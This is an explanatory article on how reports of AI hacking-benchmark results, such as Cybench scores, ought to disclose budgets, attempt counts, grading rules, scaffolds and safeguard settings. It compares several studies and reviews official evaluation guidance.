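Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the expected success rate as

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)

Their tests cover mathematics, programming and work in apps and command lines, but the notation suits hacking tests too. The right-hand column applies it to them:

| Symbol | Meaning | What a report on a hacking test should state |
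|---|---|---|
| M | Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, test date, safeguards on or off |
| π | Protocol, or how the model uses its attempts | Number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best of several |
| D | Tasks | Benchmark version and variant, number of tasks, any omissions |
| I | Information available to the agent | Hints, source code, descriptions of the weakness, knowledge of the budget |
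| E | Environment | Tools, internet access, active defences |
| H | Harness, or scaffold | Name and version, prompts, method of compaction |
| B | Budget | Every cap, and how much the agent actually used |

To compare two models, an evaluator changes M and keeps the other six the same. Yang and colleagues stress that a measured rate is an estimate for the stated configuration, not an intrinsic property of the model.

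The formula has no symbol for grading, which the researchers describe separately. A hacking report needs to state its grading rules, because the treatment of refusals, faults and wrong submissions can decide the result. In one protocol from the researchers' own study, a model wrote three programs and then chose which to submit. Sometimes it returned no usable choice. When the researchers counted those cases as failures, the average success rate was 8.6 percentage points lower than with a single attempt. When they instead submitted the first available program, it was 3.6 points higher than with a single attempt, at the same cost. The second rule turned 61 of 500 submissions from failures into successes, which accounts for the whole 12.2-point difference. Few readers would think to ask about this rule, but it determined whether the extra computation appeared to help.

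A report should also state caps and actual use separately. On the app tasks, one protocol had four times the budget of a single attempt, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average cost rose only from 2.0 to 2.6 cents per task. A reader who saw only the caps would greatly overestimate the extra work.

### A Cybench score with a five-turn budget

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". The paper introduces alias3-micro, a small security model from Alias Robotics, and tests it under a deliberately tight protocol. It uses a version of Cybench that splits the 40 challenges into 171 ordered questions, or subtasks. The agent sees the correct answer after each one, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the later ones. The main settings are:

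- one attempt per subtask, with at most five turns
- up to 200,000 input tokens and 32,000 output tokens
- no extended thinking, the phase in which a model reasons at length before it answers
- Cybench's original agent as the scaffold for every model

Under these limits, alias3-micro solved 36 subtasks (21.1%), compared with 13 (7.6%) for the open model from which Alias Robotics trained it. Much larger models scored higher, with Alias Robotics' alias3-max at 56.1%, Mistral Large 4 at 54.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 29.2%.

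Stating a budget lets others repeat a test, but the score still describes performance only at that budget. Opus 5.5 had five turns, which is very few for a hacking task. In the whole-challenge runs by Kassianik and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.8 made an average of 23.8 tool calls per attempt. The Opus 5.5 run also covered only 38 of the 40 challenges, but its score is calculated out of all 171 subtasks. Two challenges together contain about nine subtasks on average, so full marks on the missing two would add roughly five points and leave most of the gap with alias3-max. The scores support the claim that alias3-max does better within five turns and without extended thinking, but not that it is better at hacking in general.

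The grader affected the score of another model, Kolibri-1, which left 117 of its 171 subtasks unanswered after five turns. Cybench's original software for extracting answers found four correct ones in the model's logs. A revised rule, which takes the answer from the last line, found nine in the same logs, more than doubling the score. Mayoral-Vilches reports both figures and applies the revised rule to every model.

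A tight budget has practical advantages. Alias Robotics' earlier protocol allowed three attempts at each of 33 whole challenges, with hundreds of interactions per attempt. The strongest models now solve more than 80% of those challenges, so the test no longer separates them well. The five-turn version leaves room for scores to improve, and others can repeat it cheaply because the benchmark and alias3-micro's weights are public. It is better suited to developers tracking small models than to evaluators measuring the most a frontier model can do.

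### What existing guidance recommends

In March 2026, AISI called for evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tightly limited one. It noted that some organisations already did this, but inconsistently. In July, it also recommended publishing whole capability curves, especially when performance may still be rising. These recommendations come from one institute and are voluntary. AISI itself now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how reliability and reach change with the budget.

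*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed official guidance. The Network's ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, and it completed the document in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators should record the provider, the model and test code versions, and all relevant settings. The provider matters because two companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Evaluators should also state whether safeguards were on, explain how they combined several attempts into one score, report the uncertainty and keep full logs.

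Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best from a model, but readers rarely see this work. The Network recommends that evaluators record what they tried and discarded, and that they make these adjustments on different tasks from those used for the final score. It calls failing to separate the two sets of tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For example, an evaluator who refined an agent's prompts on Cybench and then reported its Cybench score would probably overstate how well the agent handles new hacking tasks.

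However, the Network leaves agents outside the document's scope. Many of the practices still apply to them, but for scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability the Network refers evaluators to other work, including AI 800-2, NIST's voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, and the paper by Zhu and colleagues that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The Network still cited AI 800-2 as a draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results.

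The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, runs agents in a common framework and lists cost alongside accuracy to make results easier to compare. Both come from researchers, and neither is an official standard.

The nearest thing to a cyber-specific standard is the voluntary framework the White House finalised in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). That process may help the government make its own decisions, but because it is classified, it won't help outsiders compare published scores.

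The EU comes closest to making this kind of reporting mandatory. The Network notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions as well as in the test) and reproducibility. Signing the Code is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding law. Companies that sign must make their evaluations reproducible, which is different from having to publish every budget and attempt count.

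### Three Cybench studies side by side

The table compares the five-turn protocol with two studies of whole challenges. "Not stated" marks a setting missing from the study's text.

| Setting | Kassianik and colleagues | *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* | Mayoral-Vilches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, with run dates | 6, run dates not stated | 9 |
| Tasks | 39 challenges, "hard" variant | Number and variant not stated | 171 subtasks from 40 challenges |
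| Scaffold | Simple agent in AISI's Inspect framework | D-CIPHER | Cybench's original agent |
| Budget per attempt | $2.10 for most models, turn limit not stated | $3, turn limit not stated | 5 turns, 200,000 input and 32,000 output tokens |
| Attempts per task | 3, averaged | About 1 | 1 |
| Submissions per attempt | 3 | Not stated | 1 |
| What counts as success | A submission that contains the flag | A valid flag that appears in the run | An exact answer |
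| Refusals | Given for the main models | Not stated | None listed beside the scores |
| Intervals for scores | Given for four models | Not stated | None listed beside the scores |
| Scores | 0% to 94% | Median of 36% | 5% to 56% |

Scores in different columns cannot be compared as measures of the models. The first two columns come closest to being comparable, because five of the six models in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* also appear in the study by Kassianik and colleagues. In that study, the five scored between 43.9% and 94%, with a median of 73.5%. The study did not include the sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but any score for it would have put the median of all six between about 73% and 75%, roughly twice the 36% in the D-CIPHER runs.

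The choice of models therefore can't explain the gap. Neither can the dollar cap or the definition of success, because the study with the lower scores had a higher cap and a more lenient definition. The scaffold, the task variant and faults in the test network could all have contributed, but we can't tell from the published settings how much each did.

The first and third columns could mislead a reader even more. Opus 4.8 scored about 76% in one and Opus 5.5 scored 29% in the other. A reader who saw both scores labeled only "Cybench" might conclude that Anthropic's newer model is much worse at hacking than the older one.

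Comparisons within a column are much safer. Kassianik and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 the same tasks, scaffold, cap and number of submissions. GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% (95% interval 87.2% to 99.2%) and V4 Flash scored 86.3% (76.9% to 94.9%). Although those intervals overlap, GPT-5.5 leads by 7.7 percentage points (1.7 to 15.4) when the two are compared challenge by challenge. V4 Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 12.0 points (1.7 to 23.1). DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't belong in this ranking because its cap was only $0.75. In Mayoral-Vilches's results, alias3-max solved 96 subtasks and Mistral Large 4 solved 93, which is too close to rank them with one run each.

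A useful report of a result can still be short. This one uses the details that Kassianik and colleagues published:

> GPT-5.5, tested on 14 May 2026, solved 94.0% (95% interval 87.2% to 99.2%) of 39 hard-variant Cybench challenges, averaged over three attempts at each. It ran in Inspect's ReAct agent with command-line and Python tools, and each attempt was limited to $2.10 and three flag submissions. Seven of the 117 attempts ended in refusals and count as failures.

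The paper does not specify the reasoning effort for this run or any turn limit. A summary like this should appear beside the headline score, because many readers will not read the methods section. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting and regulatory compliance, and that some people who rely on them have no technical background.

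### What the laboratories disclose

AI laboratories describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. According to Mayoral-Vilches, OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5 series report hacking scores as pass@12 over 16 attempts, and Anthropic's cards report Cybench results with extended thinking enabled. He writes that the cards omit the token and turn budget for each task, the scaffold and the sampling settings, so nobody else can reconstruct the test. Alias Robotics develops competing models, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the omitted items are the ones that matter most in the table above.

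The choice of pass@12 has a large effect on the score. The standard way to estimate pass@k from n attempts with c successes is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If OpenAI uses this formula, a single task contributes to the score as follows:

| Successes in 16 attempts | Single-attempt success rate | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
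| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | over 99.9% |

A model that solved every task once in 16 attempts would score 75% on pass@12, the same as a far more dependable model that solved three quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that such scores are legitimate upper bounds for decisions about risk, but objects to putting them on the same chart as single-attempt scores. A laboratory could easily prevent the confusion by also publishing the single-attempt rate, which it can calculate from the 16 attempts it has already run.

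Reports disclose some other settings better. For example, Anthropic explains in its system card how the safeguards differ between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to withhold the log of a successful attack, since it may contain a working exploit that could help criminals. But they can still report budgets, attempt counts and refusal rates, which contain no attack steps. Kassianik and colleagues publish their methods and overall results without operational exploit instructions, and their paper still contains enough detail for a reader to find and correct the error in its cost per solved challenge.

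The scaffold is harder to disclose, since the prompts and tools that get the most from a model could also help an attacker. An evaluator can keep these details private and still state the scaffold's version, its general design and the kinds of tools it provides. Also running the same model in a public scaffold would give outsiders a score they could compare with others.

Contamination is another reason for secrecy, and the Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. Public hacking tests also don't stay difficult for long. According to Constantin, David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. These are reasons to keep adding new tasks, some of them private, but not to hide the settings. AISI keeps its cyber tasks private and still publishes its token caps and average costs.

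A capability curve that extends to 50 million tokens is expensive to produce. The Network accepts that evaluators with little money have to set priorities, and calls the choice of priorities an open question. It makes sense to start with the details that cost almost nothing to report. Testing software can automatically record the model, the limits and the tokens used, although someone may have to add other details by hand, such as whether the provider had verified the account.

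Calculations from existing results, such as replays at lower caps and confidence intervals, come next. Kassianik and colleagues have three attempts per challenge for the GPT-5.6 models but publish no confidence intervals for them, though they could calculate these without another run. An evaluator can spend any remaining money on longer attempts or new tasks.
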